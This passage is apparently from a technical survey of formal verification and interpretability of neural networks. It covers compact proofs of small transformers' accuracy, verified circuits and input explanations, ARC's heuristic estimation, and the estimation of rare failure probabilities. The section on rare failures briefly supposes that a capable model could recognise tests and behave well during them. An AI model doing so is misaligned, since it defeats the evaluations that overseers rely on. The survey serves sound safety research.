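If we ignore position, each term depends on only one of the numbers, as in Ataei's calculation for an attention head with a fixed query. Replacing all the remaining numbers with whichever of them has the largest term can therefore only favour the wrong answer.

The program therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one repeated filler. To cover (12, 59, 60, 3), for example, it checks (12, 12, 60, 3), (59, 59, 60, 3) and a few similar sequences. There are at most $64^3$ combinations, and the program uses the least favourable order for each one.

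This cubic proof takes about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and shows that the model's average accuracy is at least 95.3%. This bound is below the true accuracy because the proof doesn't count a sequence as correct if the model fails on any ordering of one of the simpler sequences, even if the model gets the original right.

The proof's length grows slowly with the number of inputs. For models that read five, ten and twenty numbers, Gross and colleagues proved average accuracies of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% in under two minutes, although brute force is infeasible for twenty numbers. The program also identifies the groups of sequences on which it has proved the model correct. A user can therefore give some groups more weight, or compute a bound for a different distribution, without a new argument, though the resulting bound may be much worse.

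### What each piece of understanding is worth

To shorten the proof further, the program considers only pairs of numbers, of which there are $64^2 = 4{,}096$. It can therefore no longer examine the largest number, the last number and the filler together. Whatever the last number is, the model gives little attention to numbers much smaller than the largest, so the program groups all fillers that lie a certain distance below the largest and assumes the one that does the most damage when copied. It also finds the worst direct contribution over all last numbers once and reuses it. These worst cases may never occur together, and the proved accuracy drops to 70.2%.

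Even this bound depends on a trick for adding quantities that share a variable. Suppose two terms are 10 and −10, or −10 and 10, depending on the largest number, and each also varies by up to 1 for unrelated reasons. Their sum is never below −2, but minimising them separately gives $-11 - 11 = -22$. If the program first moves the first term's average for each largest number into the second term, the large parts cancel and the minimum is −2. Without this step, the proved accuracy is 34.9%.

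The 64-by-64 table of attention scores is almost exactly a rank-one matrix. Its main component is about 620 times as large as the next, so a single "size" for each number nearly determines the whole table. The program can save more computation by using this pattern and bounding the remainder instead of computing the full table. It can treat the direct contributions in the same way.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
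|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Triples (cubic) | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Pairs (sub-cubic) | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Pairs, without the averaging trick | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Pairs, simplified attention table | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the remainder | $2^{22}$ | 28.4% |
| Pairs, simplified direct contributions | $2^{21}$ | 63.3% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the remainder | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% |

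The last figure amounts to about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. This row uses the same model and general explanation as the row above, so almost all of the loss comes from how the program bounds a part that barely affects the model's answers.

The simplified tables don't reduce the number of operations at this size, but they make these parts of the calculation grow more slowly with the vocabulary. The program still has to compute the copying table in full, because Gross and colleagues found no description of the weights' copying mechanism that requires less computation.

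They also counted how many values each proof has to look up because the explanation doesn't supply them. The count is $2^{30}$ for brute force (64 scores for every sequence), about $2^{14}$ for the cubic proof (mostly the entries of three 64-by-64 tables), and between $2^{12}$ and $2^{13}$ for the shorter proofs. Shorter proofs thus required more understanding, but gave weaker bounds because each simplification discards some detail.

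A fair comparison between explanations therefore needs proofs of roughly the same length. Among proofs that simplify the attention table, the bounds were tighter for models whose table was closer to rank one. In the clearest case, closeness to rank one explained 41% of the variation in tightness between models, so the bound reflects the quality of an explanation only loosely.

### Errors with no structure

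After the program removes the main pattern from the attention table, the remainder looks like random noise. Gross and colleagues call such remainders structureless. Their effect is small in practice because their positive and negative parts mostly cancel, but pessimal ablation assumes that these parts combine in the most harmful way.

The remainder of the attention table is a product of four matrices. What matters is the largest difference between two entries in the same row, since softmax depends only on differences between scores. Gross and colleagues give the following figures for one example:

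| Method | Largest difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply everything out | 1.8 |
| Double the largest entry of the product | 2.0 |
| Multiply out part of the product and bound the rest | 5.7 |
| Bound each matrix separately | 97 |

The method that needs the least computation overstates the difference by a factor of about 54, because it allows for the worst case in each of three matrix multiplications. Each multiplication adds up 32 products. If each product were 1 or −1 at random, the sum would typically be about $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$, but the worst case is 32. Over three multiplications, the typical result is about 181 and the worst case is $32^3 = 32{,}768$, or 181 times as large. With vectors of 768 entries, as in GPT-2 small, each multiplication would overstate the result by a factor of about 28 instead of 5.7.

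Gross told Filan that multiplying out the matrices of even a large network wouldn't take much computation if the network contained only matrices. The difficulty comes from the nonlinear functions between them, such as ReLU, because the program would have to consider all the ways in which these could interact. That could take as much computation as running the model on every input. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why small errors don't build up from layer to layer.

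One remedy is to fine-tune the model to remove noise that serves no purpose, which should leave its behaviour almost unchanged. Noise from circuits that are useful elsewhere is harder to remove. Such circuits usually interfere very little, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, but proving this means comparing every pair of directions. Gross suggests arranging the directions systematically so that a short argument covers them all.

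Another remedy is to give up strict proof for the noisy parts and either sample some of their values or use a heuristic estimate that treats them as random. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the original work, favours heuristic estimates. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. Gross is more optimistic and told Filan that no fundamental obstacle to larger proofs had appeared so far.

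### A proof that exposed gaps in earlier explanations

Compact proofs have been most useful for comparing rival explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, studied small networks with one hidden layer. Each network receives two of the 120 possible reorderings of five objects and has to output the reordering that results from applying both in turn, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

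Two earlier teams had explained these networks differently. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues argued that the network represents each reordering as a matrix and multiplies the matrices, but they did not explain what the ReLUs do. Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued that each neuron responds in nearly the same way to a family of reorderings, such as all those that move the first object to third place.

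Wu and colleagues found a structure that explains both observations. In the simplest case, the network has learned five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and each reordering of the objects rearranges these points. The network has a neuron for every pair of points. Changing the input rearranges the contributions among the neurons without changing their total, so the correct answer leads by the same margin on all 14,400 inputs.

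The proof uses this symmetry in four steps:

1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Run it once to find the correct answer's lead, which is the same for every input.
3. Bound how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones on each input.
4. Count the inputs on which the lead is larger than this difference. The real network must be right on all of them.

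Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks, and this method proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of them. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for running the network on every input. For about half of the networks it proved nothing. Wu and colleagues examined these failures and found that many of the networks did differ from the explanation. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of points, and in others a direction varied between pairs when it should have been the same for all of them. Among the 55% of networks with neither fault, the average bound was 91.7%.

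Wu and colleagues also turned the explanation by Stander and colleagues into a proof, which gave a lower bound on accuracy of 0% for every network. They acknowledge that this doesn't refute the explanation, but the earlier evidence for it was weak too. Stander and colleagues had supported it with interventions on the network. When Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network for which the explanation can't be true, the results still seemed to support it.

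### An MLP that computes an integral

The transformer that finds the largest number has no MLP, and Gross regards nonlinear parts such as MLPs as the hardest to compress. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied the MLP of a transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. The model has one layer, four heads with fixed attention weights, and an MLP with 512 neurons.

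Earlier work had shown that the model places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $ka$, for a few values of $k$. Going past 58 leads back to 0. Attention averages the points for $a$ and $b$, which gives a point at the angle $k(a+b)/2$ or directly opposite. The MLP has to turn this half angle into the full angle $k(a+b)$. Earlier researchers had tried every input and confirmed that it does, but they hadn't explained how.

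Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b) + \phi\right)\right] \cos(kc + 2\phi)\, d\phi = \tfrac23 \cos\big(k(a + b - c)\big).$$

The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. Each neuron has its own angle $\phi$ and contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve. The angle of its output weights is almost exactly twice that of its input weights, as the formula requires.

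This explanation lets a program bound the MLP's error without trying any inputs. Yip and colleagues separate out a linear part, which leaves a curve whose slope is at most 2 for all $a$, $b$ and $c$. A rectangle of width $r$ centred on its neuron's angle therefore has an error of at most $r^2/2$. Adding up these bounds takes time proportional to the number of neurons.

For the four values of $k$ in their main model, the proved limits on the error were between 48% and 70% of the integral's typical size, while the actual errors were between 3% and 5%. Any limit below 100% shows that the explanation captures something real, but these limits are more than ten times too high. This is again mainly because errors partly cancel where the rectangles are too dense in one place and too sparse in the next, and Yip and colleagues know of no quick way to prove by how much.

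They also explained why the model does well on some pairs of numbers where, under the earlier account, it should do badly. The result of the integral is multiplied by $|\cos(k(a-b)/2)|$, which is close to zero for those pairs, but most neurons also carry a weaker signal at twice the main frequency, which helps exactly where the main signal fades. The theorem limits the error of the MLP's main calculation but doesn't directly establish the accuracy of the whole model.

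Gross told Filan that the methods for bounding the difference between the real and the idealized network carried over from the first study to both of these. But the researchers had to work out new explanations each time.

### Automating the explanation

Having to write a new proof by hand for every model and task is a serious obstacle to verifying larger models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to avoid this using crosscoders. A crosscoder is a separate network trained to represent a model's activations in all layers at once as a sum of a few features from a long list. A general method for turning a crosscoder into a proof would apply to any model that has a trained crosscoder.

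The recipe follows the error from layer to layer. Let $\varepsilon_l$ be a limit on the distance between the model's real activations in layer $l$ and the crosscoder's description of them. If the layer can magnify differences by a factor of at most $K_l$, then

$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\, \varepsilon_{l-1} + e_l$$

is a valid limit, where $e_l$ bounds the new error that arises in this layer. With a magnification of 3 and a new error of 0.1 in every layer, the limit grows from 0.1 to 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0 within four layers.

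Part of the new error comes from treating features separately. Suppose two features contribute 3 and −2 to the same neuron. Together they give $\text{ReLU}(1) = 1$, but the stronger feature alone gives $\text{ReLU}(3) = 3$. The difference of 2 equals the size of the weaker contribution, so the proof is tighter if a single feature dominates each neuron.

The experiments used a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories. In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature accounted for 30% of the total contribution to a neuron on average. Penalising the other contributions during training raised this to 60%, and the crosscoder still reproduced the activations almost as well. The bounds were informative for single MLP layers but ruled nothing out for the whole model.

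The largest transformers with a useful compact proof of their overall accuracy are therefore still those that find the maximum of a list. They have roughly 10,000 weights, about a ten-thousandth as many as GPT-2 small. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe scaling the method to much larger models as an open problem. In 2025 they listed a forthcoming paper by Louis Jaburi, Ronak Mehta, Soufiane Noubir and Gross on fine-tuning networks to match their interpretation, one of the remedies for structureless errors.

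Gross and colleagues also list automatic interpretation and automatic proof-writing among the open problems. A compact proof would be a good target for an AI system that explains networks, because a plausible but false explanation can't get a high score. Such a system could do the work that people now do by hand, but it couldn't find a short proof where none exists, which may often be the case for structureless errors.

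## Circuits and input explanations proved over whole regions

To write a compact proof, someone first has to work out how the model computes its answer. But a verifier can automatically certify a simpler kind of explanation, which only lists the parts of an input or network that are enough to produce an output. The guarantee covers a region around chosen inputs, not every input.

### Input features that settle the prediction

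Suppose a classifier labels a photograph as a stop sign. Which pixels are enough to settle that label? Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, call a set $S$ of input features sufficient if

$$\forall \tilde{x} \in B_\varepsilon(x): \; \text{label}(x_S;\, \tilde{x}_{\bar S}) = \text{label}(x).$$

The features in $S$ keep their original values, while the others can take any values within $\varepsilon$ of the originals. This is the usual robustness property with some inputs held fixed, so an ordinary verifier can check it.

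Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with a small three-input network. On the input (0, 1, 1), it gives class 1 a score of 15 and class 2 a score of 46. If the last two features stay at 1 and the first varies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic bounds the class 1 score within [15, 22] and the class 2 score within [46, 55]. Class 2 always scores higher, so the last two features are sufficient. The third feature alone is also sufficient.

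The complete input is always sufficient, so an explanation is useful only if it is small. A greedy algorithm starts with all the features in the explanation and tries to free them one at a time. If the verifier proves that the label still can't change, the feature stays free. Otherwise it goes back into the explanation. This takes one verifier call per feature, or 784 calls for a 28-by-28-pixel image of a digit.

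If the verifier gives a definite answer on every call, the resulting set is minimal, meaning that each remaining feature is necessary given the others. Freeing more features only gives the label more ways to change, so a feature that was necessary at one step is still necessary at the end. Testing the features in a different order could still lead to a smaller set.

To save time, Bassan and colleagues merge neurons that behave alike. The smaller network outputs a range that always contains the original network's output, so any set sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If a check fails, the program tests the counterexample on the original network. If that network's label doesn't change, the program splits some of the merged neurons and tries again.

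The table shows average times per image, and the average explanation size when the program had to stop early (after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds respectively).

| Images | Time, original network | Time, merged neurons | Pixels at time limit, original | Pixels at time limit, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 208 s | 122 s | 409 of 784 | 204 of 784 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 of 1,024 | 308 of 1,024 |
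| Traffic signs | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 of 1,024 | 231 of 1,024 |

Anchors, a popular method that chooses features by sampling, took about a second or less per image, but its explanations were sufficient for only 25% of the digits, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the photographs.

A proved explanation depends heavily on the radius, which was 0.01 for digits and traffic signs and 0.001 for the photographs. If the label stays the same under every change of up to that size to the whole image, even the empty set is sufficient. A sufficient set of 204 pixels in a digit image guarantees the label only when each of the other 580 pixels changes by at most 0.01. An explanation may also be large because the network is fragile, rather than because the reason for the label is complicated.

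Timeouts also make explanations larger, because the algorithm has to keep any feature the verifier can't resolve. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) gives an example with nine features. The verifier proves that features 1 to 5 and 8 can vary together, finds a counterexample for feature 6, and runs out of time on 7 and 9. The usual explanation then consists of features 6, 7 and 9, although 7 and 9 may be irrelevant.

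De Palma and colleagues instead list unsettled features separately and let them vary in later checks. In the example, feature 7 stays unsettled, and the verifier finds counterexamples for 6, 8 and 9. Feature 8 changes status because feature 7 can now vary with it.

They applied this to a convolutional digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLUs. Earlier methods for minimal explanations scaled poorly beyond tens of ReLUs or a small number of input features. For one digit and a radius of 0.25, the usual explanation covered much of the image, while the pixels with actual counterexamples covered only a small part and pointed to a recognisable change in the digit's shape.

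Sufficient sets suit verifiers because they are closely related to robustness. *Verified SHAP* (2026) uses ideas from verification to compute proved bounds on a different kind of explanation, SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the input features.

### Joining a circuit to its network

Hadad and colleagues apply the same approach to a network's components. They require the outputs of the circuit and the full network to stay within a tolerance $\delta$ of each other. Because a verifier accepts only one network, they join the full network and a copy of it into a single network with a shared input. In the copy, every component outside the circuit has a constant value. The verifier then bounds the difference between the two outputs.

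Joining the network and the circuit can give a tighter bound on the difference between their outputs. For example, suppose the network is $y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$ and the proposed circuit keeps the first neuron and replaces the second with zero. For $x$ in $[0.1, 0.9]$, both output $x$. A verifier that bounds the two outputs separately finds only that each lies in $[0.1, 0.9]$, which allows a difference of up to 0.8. In the joined network, linear bounds give a difference of $x - x = 0$.

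On the wider region $[-0.1, 1.1]$, the circuit no longer matches the network exactly. At $x = -0.1$ the network outputs 0.1 and the circuit outputs 0, so the claim holds only if the tolerance is at least 0.1. A test at $x = 0.5$ would not reveal the difference.

Hadad and colleagues call this property input robustness. They also define patching robustness, in which the circuit's own input stays fixed and the replacement values vary. The full network runs on another input $z$ from the region, and the copy uses the activations that $z$ produces outside the circuit. In the example, if the circuit's input is 0.5 and $z$ lies in $[-0.1, 1.1]$, the second neuron contributes between 0 and 0.1, so the output lies between 0.5 and 0.6. Zero or mean ablation tests a single replacement value, while a proof of patching robustness covers every value that an input in the region can produce.

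A version with three branches proves both properties at once. One branch supplies the replacement values, one is the full network, and one is the circuit.

### Four meanings of "minimal"

A proof of sufficiency doesn't show that a circuit is small, since the full network always agrees with itself. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four notions of minimality using a network with two binary inputs and six components:

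$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means XOR, and the network outputs the XOR of all six components. Equal terms cancel in pairs, leaving $x_2$. A circuit counts as faithful here if it outputs $x_2$ on all four inputs.

| Notion | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks it | All six components |
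| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller circuit inside it is faithful | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit in the network has fewer components | $v_1$ |

The circuit of all six components is only quasi-minimal, because removing $v_1$ breaks it but removing $v_6$ does not. The circuit $v_1, v_2, v_3$ stops being faithful if any one component is removed, but stays faithful if $v_2$ and $v_3$ are both removed. The circuit $v_2, v_4$ contains no smaller faithful circuit, but $v_1$ alone is also faithful.

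Weaker notions of minimality take fewer verifier calls. A binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit by removing components in blocks. It needs about 14 calls for 10,000 components, while one greedy pass needs 10,000 calls. Repeating the pass until no single component can be removed guarantees local minimality, but may take 50 million calls.

The savings can leave a circuit much larger than necessary. In the example, a binary search that starts by removing $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ returns the entire network. A greedy pass that starts from $v_6$ removes only $v_6$ and keeps the other five components, although one would be enough.

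The greedy algorithm does better on input explanations because fixing another feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient. Circuits lack this property, which Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity. In the example, $v_1$ alone is faithful, but adding $v_2$ makes the circuit unfaithful.

If a circuit must have both input and patching robustness, monotonicity provably holds under two conditions. The region that supplies the replacement values must contain the input region, and any mixture of activations from different inputs must be one that a single input can produce. One greedy pass then gives a subset-minimal circuit.

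The condition on mixtures is hard to meet. In the two-neuron network, $x = 1$ gives the activations (1, 0) and $x = -1$ gives (0, 1), but no input gives (1, 1). Allowing each activation to vary independently would satisfy the condition, but the circuit would then have to work under combinations that never occur.

Monotonicity also makes it possible to find the smallest faithful circuit without checking every candidate. A group of components is a blocking set if removing it from the full network breaks faithfulness. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. If {A} and {B, C} are blocking sets, a faithful circuit needs A and either B or C, so it has at least two components. No faithful circuit can be smaller than the smallest collection of components that includes a member of every known blocking set. If the verifier also proves that this collection is faithful,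 it is the smallest possible circuit.

### Results on small vision networks

Hadad and colleagues tested four small vision networks and no language models. One network classifies digits, one photographs and one traffic signs. The fourth, TaxiNet, estimates a control value for a taxiing aircraft from a picture of the runway. The circuits' components were single neurons in the digit network, which has 10,479 parameters, and convolutional filters in the others. Each circuit had to account for three images, which in the classifiers all came from one class. The team used the verifier α,β-CROWN and allowed 45 seconds of branch and bound per call.

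One version of the greedy algorithm checked each removal only on the three images, and the other proved input robustness over a region around them. The table shows average circuit sizes and the share of tested circuits that the verifier later found to be robust over that region.

| Network | Components | Tested circuit | Tested circuits that were robust | Proved circuit | Time for proved circuit |
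|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| Digits (MNIST) | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

Finding a tested circuit took less than half a second on average. The tested circuits contained most of the right components. On the digit network, the tested circuit missed an average of 4.1 neurons that were in the proved circuit and included an average of 0.8 that were not.

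The comparison puts testing at a disadvantage, because the tested version was checked only on the three original images. Adding adversarially altered copies of them would probably have narrowed the gap with much less computation than verification, though without a guarantee.

The success rate of the tested circuits also depends on the criterion. For the classifiers, the main experiments required only that the correct label's score stay within a tolerance (2.0 for digits). Other labels' scores were not constrained, so a circuit could meet this criterion and still choose a different label. Hadad and colleagues then tried requiring the winning label to keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up. Under that criterion, 73% of the tested digit circuits were robust, with an average of 5.2 neurons, compared with 12.0 for the proved circuits.

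A larger region makes the proof stronger but the explanation less informative. When the radius for digits rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the average proved circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons, and none of the tested circuits was robust. On TaxiNet, doubling the radius from 0.005 to 0.01 left 7.9 of the 8 filters in the circuit, which is almost the whole network.

For patching robustness, 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed the later check. These rates exclude checks that timed out, which made up 31% of the total for the photographs. The proved circuits were about the same size as the ablation circuits on most networks. On the photographs, they contained an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters and took 90 minutes each.

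On the digit network, the proved circuits had 17.0 neurons, while the tested ones had 20.0 with zero ablation and 19.2 with mean ablation. This is surprising because proof sounds like the stricter requirement. The likely reason is that the replacement values came from inputs very close to the original image, so they barely differed from the original activations. If the region shrinks to a single point, patching changes nothing and even an empty circuit passes. Patching robustness over a small region is therefore weak evidence that the components outside the circuit are unimportant.

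Hadad and colleagues tried the blocking-set method on 50 digit images, using sets of up to three neurons. A network of 34 neurons has 6,579 such sets, so they ran the checks in parallel. In some runs, the size of the greedy circuit equalled the lower limit. They excluded one run that produced an empty circuit because the requirement was trivially true.

The obstacle to using these methods on a small language model is the difficulty of each verifier call, which would have to propagate bounds through two joined copies of a transformer. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that transformers remain a major challenge for verifiers. The number of calls would be manageable, since GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, and one greedy pass over them would take 156 calls.

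### Small circuits and behaviour elsewhere

Faster verifiers would not remove all the difficulty, because finding small circuits is itself hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) showed that deciding whether an MLP has a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces its output is NP-complete, even for one input. The problem remains hard for shallow networks. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can reliably get close to the smallest size either, by any of the five notions of approximation they considered.

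Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is complete for $\Sigma_2^p$, a complexity class that most theorists believe is harder than NP. Even checking one candidate circuit is a hard verification problem. The regions that Hadad and colleagues use fall between a finite set of inputs and the whole input space, since they contain infinitely many inputs but only ones near a few images.

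Finding a quasi-minimal circuit for one input is easy, however. Adolfi and colleagues argue that common discovery algorithms, which remove one component at a time, are well suited to finding such circuits but are unlikely to find ones that are minimal or faithful everywhere. They think this partly explains why circuits that match a model on one dataset often fail on others. In many cases, though, the reason may simply be that nobody tested the circuit on other data. As with verification, finding circuits in trained networks could be easier than in the worst case, which Adolfi and colleagues consider possible but think the evidence so far is against. Their results apply to transformers when the search is for circuits among the neurons of the MLP blocks.

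A proof around three images of a bird does not cover a fourth image, even one of the same bird. The proved circuits for the photographs also varied widely in size, averaging 19.2 filters with a standard deviation of 10.2, so a circuit for one set of images can be several times as large as a circuit for another. No single circuit should be taken as the network's way of recognising birds.

To reach a broader conclusion, one could fix a circuit, draw many new images at random, and try to prove agreement around each one. The share of successful proofs would support a statistical certificate for the distribution the images came from, though it would leave uncertainty about rare inputs.

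### The best description of a neuron on a dataset

La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, offer a different kind of guarantee. They describe a neuron by a logical formula such as "(cat or car) and white", using images in which labels mark where each concept appears. The score of a formula is its overlap with the neuron's activity:

$$\frac{\text{locations where the neuron fires and the formula is true}}{\text{locations where the neuron fires or the formula is true}}.$$

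If a neuron fires at locations 1, 2 and 3, and a concept appears at 1, 2 and 4, the score is 2/4. Trying every formula would take about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ operations in one standard setting, which is too slow. So earlier methods used beam search, which extends only a few of the best partial formulas at each step and can miss the best complete one.

La Rosa and Gilpin calculate the highest score any extension of a partial formula could reach. If that score is below the best found so far, the program can safely discard the partial formula, much as branch and bound discards settled cases. They found that 10% to 40% of the formulas from beam search were not optimal when concepts overlapped in the images.

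The method guarantees that no formula scores higher on that dataset among those up to a chosen length that use each concept at most once and combine concepts with "and", "or" and "and not". The best formula may still fit the neuron badly, and the neuron may respond differently to images outside the dataset. The experiments used convolutional networks, and La Rosa and Gilpin leave transformers to future work.

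## Estimating a model's behaviour by analysis without a proof

Compact proofs and circuit certificates must allow for the worst case in everything an explanation leaves out, and that case is often far from what a network does. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers proofs about large networks unworkable. Its researchers instead calculate a network's average behaviour from its weights, filling gaps in the calculation with plausible assumptions. The result is a heuristic estimate, a single figure without a proof that it is correct.

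### The presumption of independence

The most important of these assumptions is the presumption of independence, which mathematicians have long used informally. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, set out the problem of making it precise. If you know the averages of two quantities $X$ and $Y$ but nothing about how they are related, you estimate

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y].$$

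A small circuit, based on one of their examples, shows how this works. Three input bits are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and two intermediate values are

$$A = (z_1 \text{ or } z_2) \text{ and } (z_1 \oplus z_3), \qquad B = (z_2 \text{ or } z_3) \text{ and } (z_1 \oplus z_3).$$

The output is 1 if exactly one of $A$ and $B$ is 1. How often does that happen? Each "or" is true with probability 3/4 and the XOR with probability 1/2, so $A$ and $B$ are each 1 with probability 3/8. If they were independent, exactly one of them would be 1 with probability

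$$2 \times \tfrac38 \times \tfrac58 = \tfrac{30}{64} \approx 47\%.$$

The true figure is 25%, because only the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) give an output of 1. The estimate is too high because $A$ and $B$ share the condition $z_1 \oplus z_3$ and so tend to have the same value.

A proof that used only the probabilities of $A$ and $B$ would have to allow for every possible relation between them. If $A$ and $B$ always agreed, the output would never be 1, and if they were never both 1, it would be 1 in six cases out of eight. The proof could therefore show only that the probability of a 1 is between 0 and 75%. This range is correct, unlike the estimate, but it is less precise.

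### How an estimate changes

Accounting for the condition that $A$ and $B$ share improves the estimate. Both are 1 for two of the eight inputs, which is more than the 9/64 that independence implies. Replacing 9/64 with 2/8 gives the exact value, $\tfrac38 + \tfrac38 - 2 \times \tfrac28 = \tfrac28$.

A correction can also overturn an estimate. A random number $x$ below a million has a roughly $1/\ln(1{,}000{,}000)$, or 7%, chance of being prime. If "$x$ is prime" and "$x + 1$ is prime" were independent, both would be true for about 5,200 values of $x$ below a million. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. For $x$ and $x + 2$, the same calculation gives 5,200, but the known corrections raise the estimate by only about 30%.

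No later argument can make a correctly proved statement false, although the statement may still fail to describe the software that runs. These estimates are not final in this way, so Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator differently from a proof checker. A proof checker returns "unknown" unless it receives a valid proof, whereas a heuristic estimator takes any number of arguments, always returns a best guess, and may change that guess when it receives another argument.

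A valid argument can make an estimate worse. Suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ are each 1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. Someone then proves that $A = 1$, which raises the estimate to 1. If $B$ and $C$ are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the error has grown from 1 to 2. Anyone who can choose which arguments to present can therefore usually mislead the estimator.

Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have, such as giving consistent answers for sums, and knew of no estimator that had all six. Their candidate estimator for circuits sometimes returned probabilities below 0 or above 1.

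### The conjecture about sampling

Running a model on random inputs also gives an estimate without a proof, so it is a natural alternative to analysis. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), Eric Neyman and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center made comparison with sampling the standard for their work. They conjecture that analysis can always do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation, and call this the matching sampling principle.

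If a network's output has variance $\sigma^2$ over the chosen inputs, the average of $N$ random runs has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/N$. According to the conjecture, every architecture has an estimator that reads the weights and a suitable explanation of them, takes about as long as $N$ runs, and has a squared error of at most $\sigma^2/N$. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights, and people needn't be able to understand it.

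As the problem is stated, the explanation could contain the answer. Neyman and colleagues therefore give the network a second input, the context, and require the estimator to be accurate on average over random contexts. A short explanation can't list the answer for every context.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, this means its estimate can't rely on unexamined inputs behaving like examined ones. Suppose a network reads 20 bits and the default estimate of its average output is 0. If the estimator checks 100 inputs and gets 1 every time, sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would keep the default of 0 for the unchecked inputs and return $100/2^{20}$, or about 0.0001, until someone supplies a reason why they should behave like the checked ones.

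This seems unreasonable if the network always outputs 1. The argument for the conjecture is that such a regularity must have a cause, and that an explanation can describe it. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, while a simple estimate predicts 50%. Detecting the difference by sampling would take about 10,000 samples. If the cause is that only the first ten bits matter, an estimator given this fact can check all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer with about a tenth of the work. But nobody has proved that a usable explanation always exists, and the conjecture would imply, among other surprising things, that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

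### Why rare failures matter most

Few methods work better than sampling for common failures, but sampling needs more runs as failures become rarer. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a tester needs billions of runs to see even a few failures. Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query models billions of times a day, so even very rare behaviour will occur. Sampling might also miss failures because a capable model could recognise tests and behave well during them.

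Neyman and colleagues give an example of what analysis could add. A program labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while seeing one catastrophe would take about $10^{18}$.

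However, the estimate is accurate only if the three conditions are independent. If the same unusual input triggers all three, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

ARC ultimately wants to train models against such estimates. Ordinary training can't correct a failure that never appears in the training samples, but a calculation from the weights might estimate its probability, which training could then reduce.

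### Rare outputs in small transformers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried this on trained transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew the input tokens independently from a fixed distribution and estimated how often the model would give a particular token the highest score. To check the estimates, they ran each model on $2^{32}$ inputs, about 4.3 billion, for each of eight input distributions. They tested tokens whose probability of getting the highest score was between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$.

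One group of methods, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the token and then corrects for the search. An input that the search makes 1,000 times as likely is given a weight of 1/1,000.

The main alternative analyses activations just before the model computes its scores. It splits each activation vector into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder, then combines each of these parts with every remainder. 10,000 activations give 100 million combinations, some of which may produce the token even if none of the original inputs did. The method treats the two parts as independent after a transformation, but the transformation removes only their linear correlation.

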